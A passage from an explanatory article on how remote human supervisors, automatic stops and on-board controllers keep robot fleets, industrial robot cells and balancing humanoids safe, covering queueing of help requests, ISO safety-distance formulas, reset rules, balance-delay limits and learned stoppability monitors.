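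The fan-out formula helps explain why path planning did best. Choosing a path takes less time than drawing one, which shortens interaction time, and one choice can carry the car up to 185 m, which lengthens neglect time. But path planning requires the car to offer a suitable path, which it always did in this experiment. If a real car requests help because its model of the road is wrong, it may offer only bad paths. Colley and colleagues therefore suggest keeping waypoint guidance as a backup.

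Participants paid little attention to the cars that were still waiting. With several requests open, they spent a little over 60% of their viewing time on the main display, around 30% on the second car and only a few percent on the request list. One participant asked for a display that would automatically switch to the most urgent case. Without that feature, a supervisor focused on one car could easily overlook a more urgent request further down the list.

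Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be appropriate and that two may be ideal, because they report that satisfaction was highest with two. However, based on the published figures, participants appear to have been less satisfied with two requests than with one. The mean score was 0.47 for two and −0.86 for one, on a scale where lower scores are better.

Only some of the robots in a fleet need help at the same time. In the queueing example with 11 robots, an average of 2.6 are receiving help or waiting for it at any moment, which is within the range that Colley and colleagues tested. But their participants were young and rested, worked with no network delay and faced only one kind of problem. The researchers describe the results as a best case. A supervisor who has worked for hours and has to switch between different kinds of failure would probably manage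 fewer requests at once.

### Should robots call for help themselves?

If every robot reports its own trouble, the supervisor no longer has to search ten streams for a failure, and the average wait of 9 s disappears. Hoque and colleagues list Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the companies whose robots request help from remote staff when the robots are at risk or cannot make progress. Most participants in the tunnel study also preferred the robot to ask for help, especially the novices.

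To ask for help, a robot needs a signal that something is wrong. Hoque and colleagues describe three such signals:

- **Constraint violation** means that the robot has already failed in a way that it cannot correct, such as falling over.
- **Uncertainty** can be measured by training several neural networks on different parts of the same data and comparing their outputs. Strong disagreement suggests that the situation is unfamiliar.
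- **Risk** is the estimated probability of a future constraint violation.

Their program ranks the robots by these signals and sends available people to the highest-ranked ones. In simulations with 100 robots, its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the methods they compared it with. This measure divides the fleet's total reward by the human time spent helping, adjusted for the numbers of people and robots. After an initial learning period, the program gives priority to robots that have failed, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk. This order gets idle robots back to work, but a system designed to prevent injuries would need to give first priority to robots at risk of causing harm.

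All of this depends on the robot detecting its own trouble. If the neural networks have all learned the same mistake, their outputs will agree and the uncertainty signal will stay low. The robot that chose the wrong tunnel was still moving, so a check for lack of progress would not have caught its error either. Olsen and Wood's users often saw a dead end well before the robot stopped in it, so a robot that called for help only when it stopped making progress would have received it later than one watched by an attentive person.

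Designers can make a robot call earlier by lowering the level of uncertainty or risk that triggers a request, but this also produces more unnecessary calls. If the delivery robots call every 150 s instead of every 300 s, the fan-out falls from 11 to 6. A supervisor who has answered many unnecessary calls may respond less carefully to the next one, as drivers may do with very early takeover requests.

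Robots can also reduce the queue by not joining it. Raeissi and Farinelli (2018), in *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction*, start from a simple rule in queueing theory. Let *R* be the benefit of receiving help, *C* the cost of each minute of waiting and *s* the average number of minutes the supervisor spends on each request. With *n* robots already in the queue, a robot should join if

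R ≥ n × C × s

If help is worth five minutes of waiting and each request takes one minute, a robot should join the queue when up to five others are ahead of it.

This rule leaves out what may happen to a robot that carries on alone. In the simulation by Raeissi and Farinelli, a boat monitoring water quality had a 90% chance of failing if it ignored a low battery, 40% if it crossed a dangerous area unaided and 20% if it risked losing its connection. The boats learned by trial and error when to ask for help, and the fleet's idle time was up to 68% lower than with a first-come, first-served queue that every boat joined. But the researchers assumed that each boat could detect these problems, and acknowledged that this may be very difficult in some settings. A policy that accepts some failures to save time is also unsuitable where a failure could injure someone.

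If a robot detects every problem and calls for help, the supervisor doesn't need to scan for trouble, but the robot still has to wait in any queue and then for the supervisor to intervene. While the supervisor is helping one robot, there may be nobody watching the others for trouble they have failed to report.

The supervisor may also not answer at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem in software assistants that handled a research group's everyday tasks, such as rescheduling meetings. In the first method tried, each assistant either made a decision itself or handed it to a person and waited. This failed badly because people did not always reply in time, and other people's plans depended on the decision.

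Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a planned sequence of steps. For example, an assistant could try to make the decision itself, postpone the meeting if it could not decide in time, and then ask the person. Postponing inconvenienced the others but gained time for a better decision. The assistants chose their sequences by weighing this inconvenience against the chance of a reply, and the group used them for more than six months. A robot can gain time in the same way only if it can reach a slow boundary. A car parked at the roadside can repeat its request after a minute without an answer, but a robot that is losing its balance cannot delay its fall while it waits for a reply.

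## The industrial robot cell: automatic stop, human restart

A fixed industrial robot can almost always stop where it is and wait for a human decision. In factories, equipment beside the robot therefore stops it, and a person decides when it may move again.

The main international standard for such robots is ISO 10218. In the current edition, Part 1 (ISO, 2025) covers the robot itself, and Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers complete robot cells, including tools, workpieces and fences. Both parts apply to workplaces that the public cannot enter, so they leave out delivery and household robots. IBF's *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, reports that the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards in September 2026. Manufacturers who follow them are therefore presumed to meet the legal requirements the standards cover.

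### One stop, step by step

Suppose a robot arm works inside a fence with one opening. A light curtain, which is a row of infrared beams between two posts, guards the opening. When a person walks through it, the following happens:

1. The person's body interrupts a beam, and the curtain switches off its output signal. A cut cable has the same effect, so that fault also stops the robot.
2. A safety controller, a computer that also checks itself for faults, registers the missing signal and commands a protective stop.
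3. The arm brakes to a standstill.
4. The stop latches, which means that it stays in force even after the person has passed the beams and the curtain is clear again.
5. A human checks that the cell is empty and presses a reset button outside the fence. The arm still doesn't move, but the controller will now accept a start command.
6. The human gives the start command.

The first three steps might take 0.3 s, with 0.1 s for the curtain and controller and 0.2 s for the arm. The last two can take minutes, and the only harm from the delay is lost production.

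### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine | Off |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then power goes off | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control | On |

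In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes separately, so the arm may leave its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the arm under control while it slows. A category 2 stop suits short interruptions because the arm can continue without powering up again, but a safety function has to monitor the stopped arm and cut the power if it moves. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

Cutting the power to a fixed arm is normally safe. Its base is bolted to the floor, and its joints have brakes that electricity holds open and springs close when the power goes off. The arm then stays where it is, whereas a legged robot would fall.

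A stopped robot can still be dangerous. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns in its technical manual that a leaking hydraulic line can let an arm drop onto a worker. A gripper may also release its load when it loses power. If the arm has already pinned someone, locked brakes keep the person trapped, and rescuers need a way to move the arm without its motors.

### What a performance level claims

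A performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL) is a claim about how rarely a safety function will fail dangerously, meaning in a way that leaves it unable to act when needed. PLs run from a (the lowest) to e, and SILs for machinery run from 1 to 3.

According to IBF, the default levels in ISO 10218-2 are PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop and PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop. PL d and SIL 2 both mean less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. PL c means fewer than three, and SIL 1 fewer than ten. A thousand cells running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so PL d would allow up to about 9 dangerous failures of the protective stop a year, and PL c up to about 26 of the emergency stop. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the stop before anyone discovers the fault.

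The previous edition required PL d for safety-related control functions generally. Designers can now use the default for each function or justify a different level with a more comprehensive risk assessment.

A performance level applies to one safety function, not to the whole robot. DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a summary by Germany's accident insurers of the standard behind performance levels, explains that designers must now define each safety function in detail. A high level also doesn't show that the function suits the hazard. If the light curtain is too close to the arm, even a reliable PL e stop will come too late.

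### How far away the curtain must be

ISO 13855 sets out how to calculate the distance between a safeguard and the danger behind it. ISO (2024) published the current edition in November 2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the general formula as

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

- *S* is the separation distance, the minimum distance in millimetres between the safeguard and the hazard zone. It can never be less than 100 mm.
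- *K* is the speed at which a person approaches: 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching arm or hand. If the higher speed gives a distance above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but the result must be at least 500 mm.
- *T* is the overall system response time in seconds, from the moment the safeguard triggers until the intended risk reduction takes effect, which here means until the arm has stopped.
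- *DDS* is the reaching distance, which is how far a body part can get through or past the safeguard before triggering it. A hand can get further through widely spaced beams.
- *Z* is a supplement for effects such as measurement uncertainty and brakes that weaken with use.

Designers calculate *T* by adding the safety devices' response time, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. If they measure *T* instead, they use the highest of ten measurements. Using the highest value follows the same reasoning as planning for the slow end of intervention time.

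For the cell in the example, with its tolerance included in the 0.3 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers

1.6 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.48 m

before the arm stops. The curtain must therefore be at least 0.48 m away before the designer adds the two allowances.

If a remote supervisor has to see the person on a screen and press a stop button, that adds the 0.83 to 1.33 s from the earlier worked example. The person walks another 1.3 to 2.1 m in that time, so the distance grows to between 1.8 and 2.6 m. This assumes that the supervisor is already looking at the right screen. In the earlier example with ten video streams, the average wait was 9 s, during which the person could walk 14.4 m. Because the supervisor's response time has no dependable upper limit, a bigger cell can't make up for it.

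The automatic stop has limits too. ISO 13855 does not cover running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover 0.9 m in 0.3 s, nearly twice the calculated distance. Designers also have to consider whether a person could reach over, under or around the beams. A light curtain does not protect against a part that flies out of the gripper.

Designers of robot cells also have to check which edition of ISO 13855 applies. ISO 10218-2 came out three months after the new edition but still cites the 2010 one, and when a reference is dated, only the cited edition applies.

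### Speed and separation monitoring

With a light curtain, the arm stops whenever someone enters the cell. In a collaborative application, by contrast, people share the space with a moving robot. The 2025 standards avoid the term "collaborative robot" because a robot that is harmless when handling a soft package may be dangerous when handling a knife.

One way to protect people in a shared space is speed and separation monitoring. Scanners or cameras measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before that distance becomes too short. The usual formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification of 2016. ISO has since incorporated most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2, which has a binding annex on the separation distance. The 2016 formula is

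Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

- *Sp* is the protective separation distance, below which the robot must already be stopping.
- *Sh* is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes.
- *Sr* is how far the robot moves towards the person before it starts braking.
- *Ss* is how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C* is how far a body part can intrude into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
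- *Zd* is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- *Zr* is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

If the person moves at a constant speed *vh* and the robot at *vr* until it brakes, then Sh = vh × (Tr + Ts) and Sr = vr × Tr, where *Tr* is the robot's reaction time and *Ts* its braking time.

Suppose the arm from the example moves towards the person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and brakes steadily for 0.2 s. The person covers 0.48 m, and the arm covers 0.1 m before braking and another 0.1 m while braking, for a total of 0.68 m before allowances. If the arm has already slowed to 0.25 m/s, the maximum for the reduced-speed function in ISO 10218-2, it needs only 0.05 s to brake at the same rate, and the total falls to 0.27 m. People can therefore come much closer to a robot that slows early before it has to stop.

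The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 deals with moving machines by adding a similar term, *SM*, to its own formula. For a machine that doesn't speed up before braking,

SM = v0 × T − (d/2) × tm²

where *v0* is the machine's starting speed, *d* its deceleration and *tm* its braking time. For the arm at 1 m/s this gives 0.2 m, the same as *Sr* and *Ss* together.

A remote supervisor does even worse here than at the light curtain, because the person and the arm move toward each other. With the person moving at 1.6 m/s and the arm at 1 m/s, the gap between them would shrink by another 2.2 to 3.5 m during the supervisor's intervention time.

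### Contact reflexes

Some collaborative applications allow the robot to touch people as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. IBF explains that the limits differ for clamping, where the body part cannot move away, and a brief push, where it can. A contact reflex is an automatic reaction to touch that helps keep the force down.

*Sub-Millisecond Reflexes for Continuous Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Škerlj and Haddadin, 2026) describes reflexes built for a Franka Panda, a lightweight seven-joint arm. A program checks the arm's positions, speeds and forces 1,000 times a second. When a value exceeds its limit, the program switches to a different control rule. One rule freezes the arm, and others move it away from the contact. Another only compensates for gravity, so the arm supports its own weight but a person can push it aside.

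The "sub-millisecond" in the title refers to the switch between control rules, not the whole reaction. Over 100 switches, the new command took 0.01 ms on average to reach the arm's control loop, and never more than 0.1 ms. With the standard open-source software, ros2_control, a switch took about 210 ms.

Relieving the force took much longer than the switch. In 30 trials, the arm ran into a rigid surface at 0.09 to 0.26 m/s, and the reflex took an average of 0.122 s to relieve the contact force. The remote intervention in the worked example would take 7 to 11 times as long.

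The reflex also couldn't reduce the initial peak in force. Škerlj and Haddadin explain that inertia determines the force during the first 10 to 20 ms of an impact, before feedback can act. In their tests, the peak was well above the 15 N that triggered the reflex. The reflex relieves the squeezing that follows, but designers have to limit the peak in advance by making the arm slower, lighter or softer. The collision trials did not include a slower controller, so they don't show how much the faster switch helped.

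*ReflexArc* (2026) does compare a faster and a slower reflex, on a humanoid robot with touch-sensitive skin. The robot's arm swung down onto a box and withdrew either immediately or after an added 20 ms delay. The first force peak was 14.25 N with the immediate reflex and 21.64 N with the delayed one. This seems to contradict the claim that feedback cannot reduce the first peak. However, the arm began to withdraw while the force was still rising, which may have been possible because the skin cushioned the impact and slowed the rise.

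Even without a long-distance network, the path from sensor to motor can be too slow. In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception* (2026), a robot finger pulled away from a pin. The command to withdraw came 10.2 ms after contact when electronics at the sensor processed the signal, and 148.6 ms after when a host computer did. The finger's motor then took about 18 ms to respond.

### The emergency stop as a supplement

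The EU's Machinery Directive treats emergency-stop buttons as a back-up to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. The button works only after someone has noticed the danger, decided to act and reached the button. A person walking towards the arm covers 0.37 m in the 0.23 s that Woods and colleagues measured for a simple button press, and a real response usually takes longer because few people in a factory stand ready with a finger on the button. The person in danger may also be facing the other way or unable to reach it.

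The emergency stop's lower default level, PL c, fits this secondary role. If the button fails, the light curtain should still protect anyone who walks in.

The button is most useful for problems the sensors were not designed to detect, such as smoke or a workpiece coming loose. It can also limit the harm once an accident has begun. A remote supervisor's stop button can help in the same ways if the problem develops slowly enough.

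Workers also use emergency stops as ordinary off switches. According to IBF, the 2025 standards require a separate normal stop, for example for the end of a shift, partly to reduce this misuse. The normal stop should bring the robot to rest safely without dropping its load.

### Why a person has to reset the cell

A light curtain detects people only as they cross it, so it can't detect someone who has walked through and is standing beside the arm. If the stop ended as soon as the curtain was clear, the robot would start moving with that person inside. OSHA describes a case in which a robot completed an automated cycle and pinned an employee against a guardrail.

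The machinery standards therefore allow an automatic restart only where it cannot create a hazardous situation. If an opening is only big enough for an arm, the light curtain stays interrupted while anyone is in danger, and the machine may be able to restart by itself. Under ISO/TS 15066, a robot with speed and separation monitoring could also resume automatically once the person had moved far enough away, because its sensors kept tracking the person. A human needs to reset the machine mainly where someone can be inside undetected.

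The rules for that reset come from ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems. *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a forum post, quotes them from an earlier edition. A person must perform the reset deliberately, on a separate, manually operated device, and it may take effect only if all the safeguards are working. The reset itself must not start any motion. The controller accepts it only when the person releases the button, so a jammed or taped-down button cannot keep resetting the cell.

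The reset button must be outside the danger zone, where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. ISO 13855 adds a calculation to ensure that the button is out of reach from inside the cell, so that nobody can reset the cell while standing next to the robot.

By contrast, a person can restart the experimental arm of Škerlj and Haddadin by touch: after a reflex, pushing the arm with more than 10 N starts its recovery. This is convenient when people and robots work closely together, but an accidental bump could also start the recovery, and anyone close enough to push the arm is close enough for it to hit them.

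A manual reset is safe only if the worker first checks that no one is in the danger zone. A worker who has reset the same cell hundreds of times may press the button without looking, or may not see a colleague crouching behind a machine. If part of the danger zone is out of sight, ISO 13849-1 requires a special procedure. *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*, from the safety equipment maker Fortress Safety, describes one with two buttons. The worker goes into the cell, checks the hidden area and presses the first button there, then leaves and presses the second button outside. If this takes longer than a set time, the controller will not accept a start command. The limit gives other people less time to enter unnoticed, but someone still could.

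ISO (2025) has drafted a separate standard, ISO 12895, on people who remain undetected inside a safeguarded space. The draft covers timed resets, sensors that detect people inside, devices that block the reset, and warnings before the machine starts.

### Resetting from a distance

A remote supervisor has plenty of time for this decision, but may not have a good enough view. The reset rules assume that the person at the button can see into the cell from there. A company using cameras instead would have to show that they give an equally good view of the whole danger zone, including behind machines and under the arm. The supervisor also needs to know that the picture is live and shows the right cell, because a frozen image of an empty cell could lead to a reset with someone inside.

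The supervisor also has to know whether anyone on site is working on the robot. ISO 10218 has requirements for remote control and for a single point of control, meaning that only one control station can start the robot at a time. If a technician in the cell has taken control with a portable panel, a remote start command must have no effect.

Someone could still walk into the cell after the supervisor has checked the camera picture and before the robot moves. The light curtain is working again by then, so it can detect that person and stop the arm. It cannot detect someone who was inside all along, so the supervisor has to confirm that the cell is empty before resetting it. If the cameras do not show the whole cell, someone on site has to go in and look before the reset.

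## Balancing humanoids: why the stop must be controlled on board

A factory arm can wait for a human decision because its brakes hold it still without power, but a two-legged robot's motors have to keep correcting its balance even while it stands still. The robot falls if the corrections stop or come too late.

A falling humanoid can injure people nearby. Some now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. Makers told the newspaper they knew of no one killed or seriously injured by a humanoid. But factories have only begun to use these robots, and the American company Agility's robots in a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage, so the record is weak evidence about the risk to people working beside them.

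### How fast a standing robot tips over

Engineers often model a standing robot as a linear inverted pendulum, which treats the whole body as one mass *m* at horizontal position *x*, moving at a constant height *h* above the floor. The floor pushes back on the foot at the centre of pressure, *p*, which the robot can move within the foot by pressing harder with the toe or heel.

This push runs along the line from *p* to the mass. Its vertical part carries the robot's weight, *mg*, so its horizontal part is mg × (x − p) / h. Dividing by *m* gives the acceleration:

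x″ = (g/h) × (x − p)

The centre of mass therefore accelerates away from the centre of pressure, and the acceleration grows with the distance between them. How quickly this happens depends only on the time constant T₀ = √(h/g), which is about 0.32 s for a centre of mass at height h = 1 m.

The position of the mass alone does not show whether the robot will fall, because a body that leans forward may already be moving back. In 2006, Pratt, Carff and colleagues proposed a measure that also includes the speed *v*. The capture point is the place where the robot would have to put its centre of pressure in order to come to rest above it:

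capture point = x + T₀ × v

Let *d* be the distance from the centre of pressure to the capture point. If the centre of pressure stays where it is, the capture point moves at a speed of v + T₀ × x″. Substituting the acceleration from the first equation turns this into d/T₀, so the distance grows exponentially:

d(t) = d₀ × e^(t/T₀)

Suppose the capture point is 2 cm in front of the centre of pressure, and the front edge of the foot is 12 cm in front of the centre of pressure. A push that sets the body moving at 6 cm/s is enough to cause this 2 cm offset. Without correction, the offset grows sixfold and the capture point reaches the edge of the foot after 0.32 × ln 6 = 0.57 s. From then on, the robot cannot recover by shifting pressure within the foot, and it falls unless it takes a step or swings its upper body.

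The fast remote intervention in the earlier worked example takes 0.83 s, by which time the capture point is 27 cm away. The slower intervention takes 1.33 s, by which time the capture point is 1.3 m away. The faster intervention would arrive in time only if the initial deviation were less than 0.9 cm.

Taking a step gives the robot some more time. If it can put its foot down 50 cm ahead, it has 1.03 s before the capture point gets that far. But swinging the leg might take 0.4 s, so the robot would have to begin the step within about 0.63 s. A shorter robot has less time to react, because T₀ is proportional to the square root of the height.

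### The longest delay that balance control can tolerate

A remote person could also try to correct the robot's balance continuously, instead of waiting for it to stumble. Control theory limits how much delay such a correction can have. In proportional-derivative control, the correction depends on how far the body leans and how fast the lean is changing. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, give a result from earlier work by Gábor Stépán, which he and Insperger later extended:

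longest delay = T / (π√2)

Here *T* is the time the body would take to swing back and forth once if it hung upside down. For a mass 1 m from the pivot, *T* is 2.0 s and the longest delay is 0.45 s.

The limit arises because the correction can be too weak or too strong. Write *a* for g/h. The proportional gain, which is the strength of the response to a lean, must exceed *a*, or gravity will overpower it. But a strong correction that arrives late makes the body sway in growing swings. With a delay τ, swaying at frequency ω sets in when the gain reaches

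(a + ω²) × cos(ωτ)

For slow swaying, this is approximately a + ω² × (1 − aτ²/2). It lies above the lower limit, *a*, only if aτ² is less than 2, which means the delay must be shorter than √(2h/g), again 0.45 s. At longer delays, any gain strong enough to resist gravity also makes the body sway out of control.

The formula assumes small angles, a constant delay, exact measurements and unlimited force, so real balancing is harder. Kovacs and colleagues had 27 people balance a virtual stick on a screen with a computer mouse, with up to 300 ms of added delay. The shortest stick they could balance grew roughly with the square of the delay, as the theory predicts. But every participant needed a longer stick than the formula requires, even though keeping it up for 20 s in one of five attempts counted as success. All were beginners with about an hour's practice, so experts might come closer to the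 limit.

Small errors make balancing much harder. In an example from Kovacs and colleagues, a 10% error in the proportional gain increases the length of the shortest stick that can be balanced from 0.71 to 1.67 m. The same error would cut the longest delay at which the 1 m pendulum can be balanced from 0.45 to about 0.29 s.

The 0.83 s is too pessimistic for this task, because someone who corrects continuously does not have to notice and assess each deviation as a new event. The participants' own reaction delay while balancing was about 0.27 s. Adding the 0.33 s of equipment and network delay from the worked example gives 0.60 s, which is still too long.

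Better control rules can raise the delay limit. A controller that also responds to acceleration can in theory tolerate 0.64 s, and *On the admissible control-loop delay for the inverted pendulum* (2022) shows that using different delays for the different signals raises this to √(6h/g), or 0.78 s. A 0.60 s loop could therefore balance the robot in theory, but in practice the controller needs precise gains and enough force. Zhang, Stepan and Insperger (2018) found in *Saturation limits the contribution of acceleration feedback to balancing against reaction delay* that a cap on the control force reduces the benefit of acceleration feedback. A robot's foot imposes such a cap because the centre of pressure cannot move past the foot's edge.

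In the ideal case, the controller can remove the limit by using a model of the body and a record of its own recent commands to predict where the body is now. *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) compared simulations of predictive control with recordings of people balancing sticks. But as with the floating object that ROTEX caught, prediction cannot account for a push that came after the last measurement. If someone bumps the robot and shifts its capture point by 1 cm, that shift grows to more than 13 cm during a delay of 0.83 s, which is past the edge of the foot in the example.

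On-board controllers avoid the problem by working much faster. China's first national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. According to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they require the robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 ms. Joint controllers should run every millisecond or faster. In 20 ms, a deviation grows by only about 6%.

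### The fail-passive gap

The standards for factory machines are based on the assumption that a machine becomes safe when its power goes off. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026) point out that cutting the power to a walking humanoid makes it fall, and they call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. A fail-passive machine stays safe without energy or computation, but a humanoid on its feet is safe only while its balance control works. A software fault, a lost sensor signal or a motor at its limit can make that control fail at any moment.

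Stopping a humanoid too abruptly can throw it off balance, so Ding and colleagues describe the task as stopping as quickly as possible while keeping the capture point within reach.

How quickly a humanoid can stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the floor, because they give it a large area of support, but if one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down in the right place before it can stand still. A safety distance has to allow for the slower case, because a person may walk in at any point in the stride.

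Waiting for a remote supervisor is also less safe for a humanoid than for a robot arm. A humanoid can safely stand and wait only while its balance control keeps working, and the longer it waits, the more likely that control is to fail before the supervisor responds.

Ding and colleagues suggest limiting walking to speeds from which the robot can recover and using physical measures to protect people if it falls. Makers can also try to make the fall less harmful. David Reger, founder of Germany's Neura Robotics, told Mint that if a knee joint of the company's 80 kg humanoid stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. This is the maker's own description, and a controlled collapse still needs some working joints.

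### A safety chain around a Unitree G1

Ding and colleagues built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, to find out how much of a humanoid's stop existing methods can certify. The robot walks between two stations along a conveyor and moves a one-inch cube. The conveyor encloses most of the 3 × 1.5 m workspace, and a light curtain guards the open side.

When a person or the robot interrupts the curtain, or someone presses the emergency stop, the following happens:

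1. A safety input module passes the signal to a safety controller outside the robot.
2. The safety controller sends a stop command by radio. It uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that numbers the messages, checks them for errors and expects each one within a set time.
3. A program on the robot's own computer receives the command and passes it to the software that controls walking and balance.
4. That software brings the robot to a balanced standstill with its motors still on.
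5. The stop latches until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it on a control panel.

In a conventional cell, the fourth step would be electrical. Ding and colleagues compare their cell with a Siemens example in which two monitored power switches cut the supply to a machine. That example's whole safety function has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, or one in about 136 million hours, and the switches account for about a fifth of this rate. In the humanoid, walking software replaces the switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for it.

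The comparison shows where the problem is but not how large it is, because the figures come from the Siemens example and Ding and colleagues have not yet recalculated the rates for the sensors and controller in their own cell. It does show that better equipment outside the robot would not close the gap. The power switches also work even if the machine's software has crashed, while the humanoid's emergency stop has no effect unless the software on the robot is working.

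Ding and colleagues label each part of the response time by where the number comes from. A specified value comes from a data sheet, a configured value from the settings, and a measured value from the cell.

| Part of the response | Origin | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | Specified | 11 ms |
| Safety input module | Configured | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller cycle | Measured | 15–40 ms |
| Radio transmission | Measured | 30–39 ms |
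| Longest transmission before the timer expires | Configured | 192 ms |
| Reception on the robot | Measured | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | Measured | 300–1,000 ms |

A stop command takes 60 to 100 ms to reach the robot when the radio works normally, well under the 0.5 to 1.0 s that a remote supervisor needs to react.

Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 s, using the measured radio delay of 39 ms. If a message takes the full 192 ms that the timer allows, the total is closer to 1.3 s. The stopping time is also only the longest one observed, and the paper does not report how many stops were measured.

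A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m in 1.1 s, or 2.0 m in 1.3 s, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, even before any allowance for reaching past the beams. The corresponding distance for the fixed arm in the earlier example was 0.48 m. If the robot is also walking towards the curtain at 0.5 m/s, the highest speed that the Chinese standards recommend near people, it could add another 0.55 m in 1.1 s. Ding and colleagues set out this calculation but publish no distance for their cell.

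### When the link fails

If messages stop arriving, the timer expires and the robot stops by itself. Ding and colleagues tested this by switching off the radio access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and halting the safety controller. They ran each test three times, and in all 12 trials the robot reached a stable standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 s without falling.

They say that these times match the sum of the timer and the robot's stopping time, but that sum is at most 1.19 s, and the slowest trial took slightly longer. Twelve successes are also weak evidence of reliability, because a stop that failed one time in five would still have a 7% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. All four methods interrupted equipment outside the robot, so the trials do not show what happens when the robot's own computer fails.

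Ding and colleagues do not claim a performance level for the complete system. The robot's computer and the link between the receiving program and the walking software are ordinary commercial components without safety ratings. The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but they leave the scanner out of the safety argument because nobody has established how reliable it is. They have yet to report false alarms and stopping distances at different speeds.

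Even the stop category of a balanced halt is uncertain. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare it to category 1, but the motors stay on, so it looks more like category 2, which an emergency stop may not use.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

If stopping can fail, the robot needs to predict whether a stop would work. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) ask, "If we press the button, would the robot survive the stop?" The researchers come from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, and three of them also co-wrote the four-author fail-passive paper.

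They assume that the robot has a fallback controller, a simpler controller that takes over from the normal one and brings the robot to a minimal risk condition. In this case, the condition is a stable upright stance with both feet on the floor. Safe-stoppability is the probability that the fallback controller succeeds from a given state *x*:

V(x) = probability that the robot reaches the stance within the time limit, without falling, colliding or exceeding a joint limit on the way

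The state x includes the positions and speeds of the robot's joints. It counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. A better fallback controller makes more states stoppable.

A runtime monitor, a program that checks the robot's state during operation, could use this probability to trigger the stop while it can still succeed. The normal controller would stay in control until the robot was about to leave the region from which it can stop safely.

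Nobody can calculate V(x) exactly for a robot with 29 joints that makes and breaks contact with its surroundings. Sun and colleagues therefore train a neural network to estimate it, using a method they call PRISM:

1. They record the robot doing its normal task, which is to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another place and put it down.
2. They pick states from these recordings and start the fallback controller from each one in simulation. A stop that ends in the stable stance gets the label "safe", and one that ends in a fall or a collision gets "unsafe".
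3. They train the network on these labels.
4. They test it on a separate set of states to find where its errors are largest.
5. They record more runs, pick many states from the regions with large errors and few from elsewhere, label them and train the network again.

The simulator can start from any recorded state, whereas a real robot would have to get into that state each time and might break if the stop failed. The network learns probabilities from yes-or-no labels. If 90 of 100 very similar states are safe, its training error for them is lowest when it outputs 0.9.

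The table shows the results in simulation, where "even sampling" means picking states at regular intervals.

| Method | Runs recorded | States labelled | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, first round | 3 | 715 | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| PRISM, after 17 more rounds | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

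PRISM came close to the best result with about 42% fewer labelled states. It still missed about one unsafe state in eight.

A more cautious threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. At the most cautious setting tested, the monitor correctly identified 99.38% of unsafe states but only 62% of safe ones. A robot that stopped at every alarm would struggle to finish its task, and if each stop latched, someone would have to reset the robot every time. At a balanced setting, the monitor correctly identified about 94% of both safe and unsafe states.

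These results are more informative about collisions than about falls. In the simulated task, unsafe stops typically happened when the robot's legs were still and its arms hit something on the way to the final pose. The estimated risk therefore peaked while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, and was low during steady walking.

When floor friction was higher than in training, falls became more common and the share of unsafe states the monitor recognised dropped from 88.8% to 74.7%. Sun and colleagues explain that the feet gripped instead of sliding slightly, so hard braking tipped the robot over the edge of its foot. The training data contained few falls of this kind. In a factory, new flooring or new rubber soles could have the same effect.

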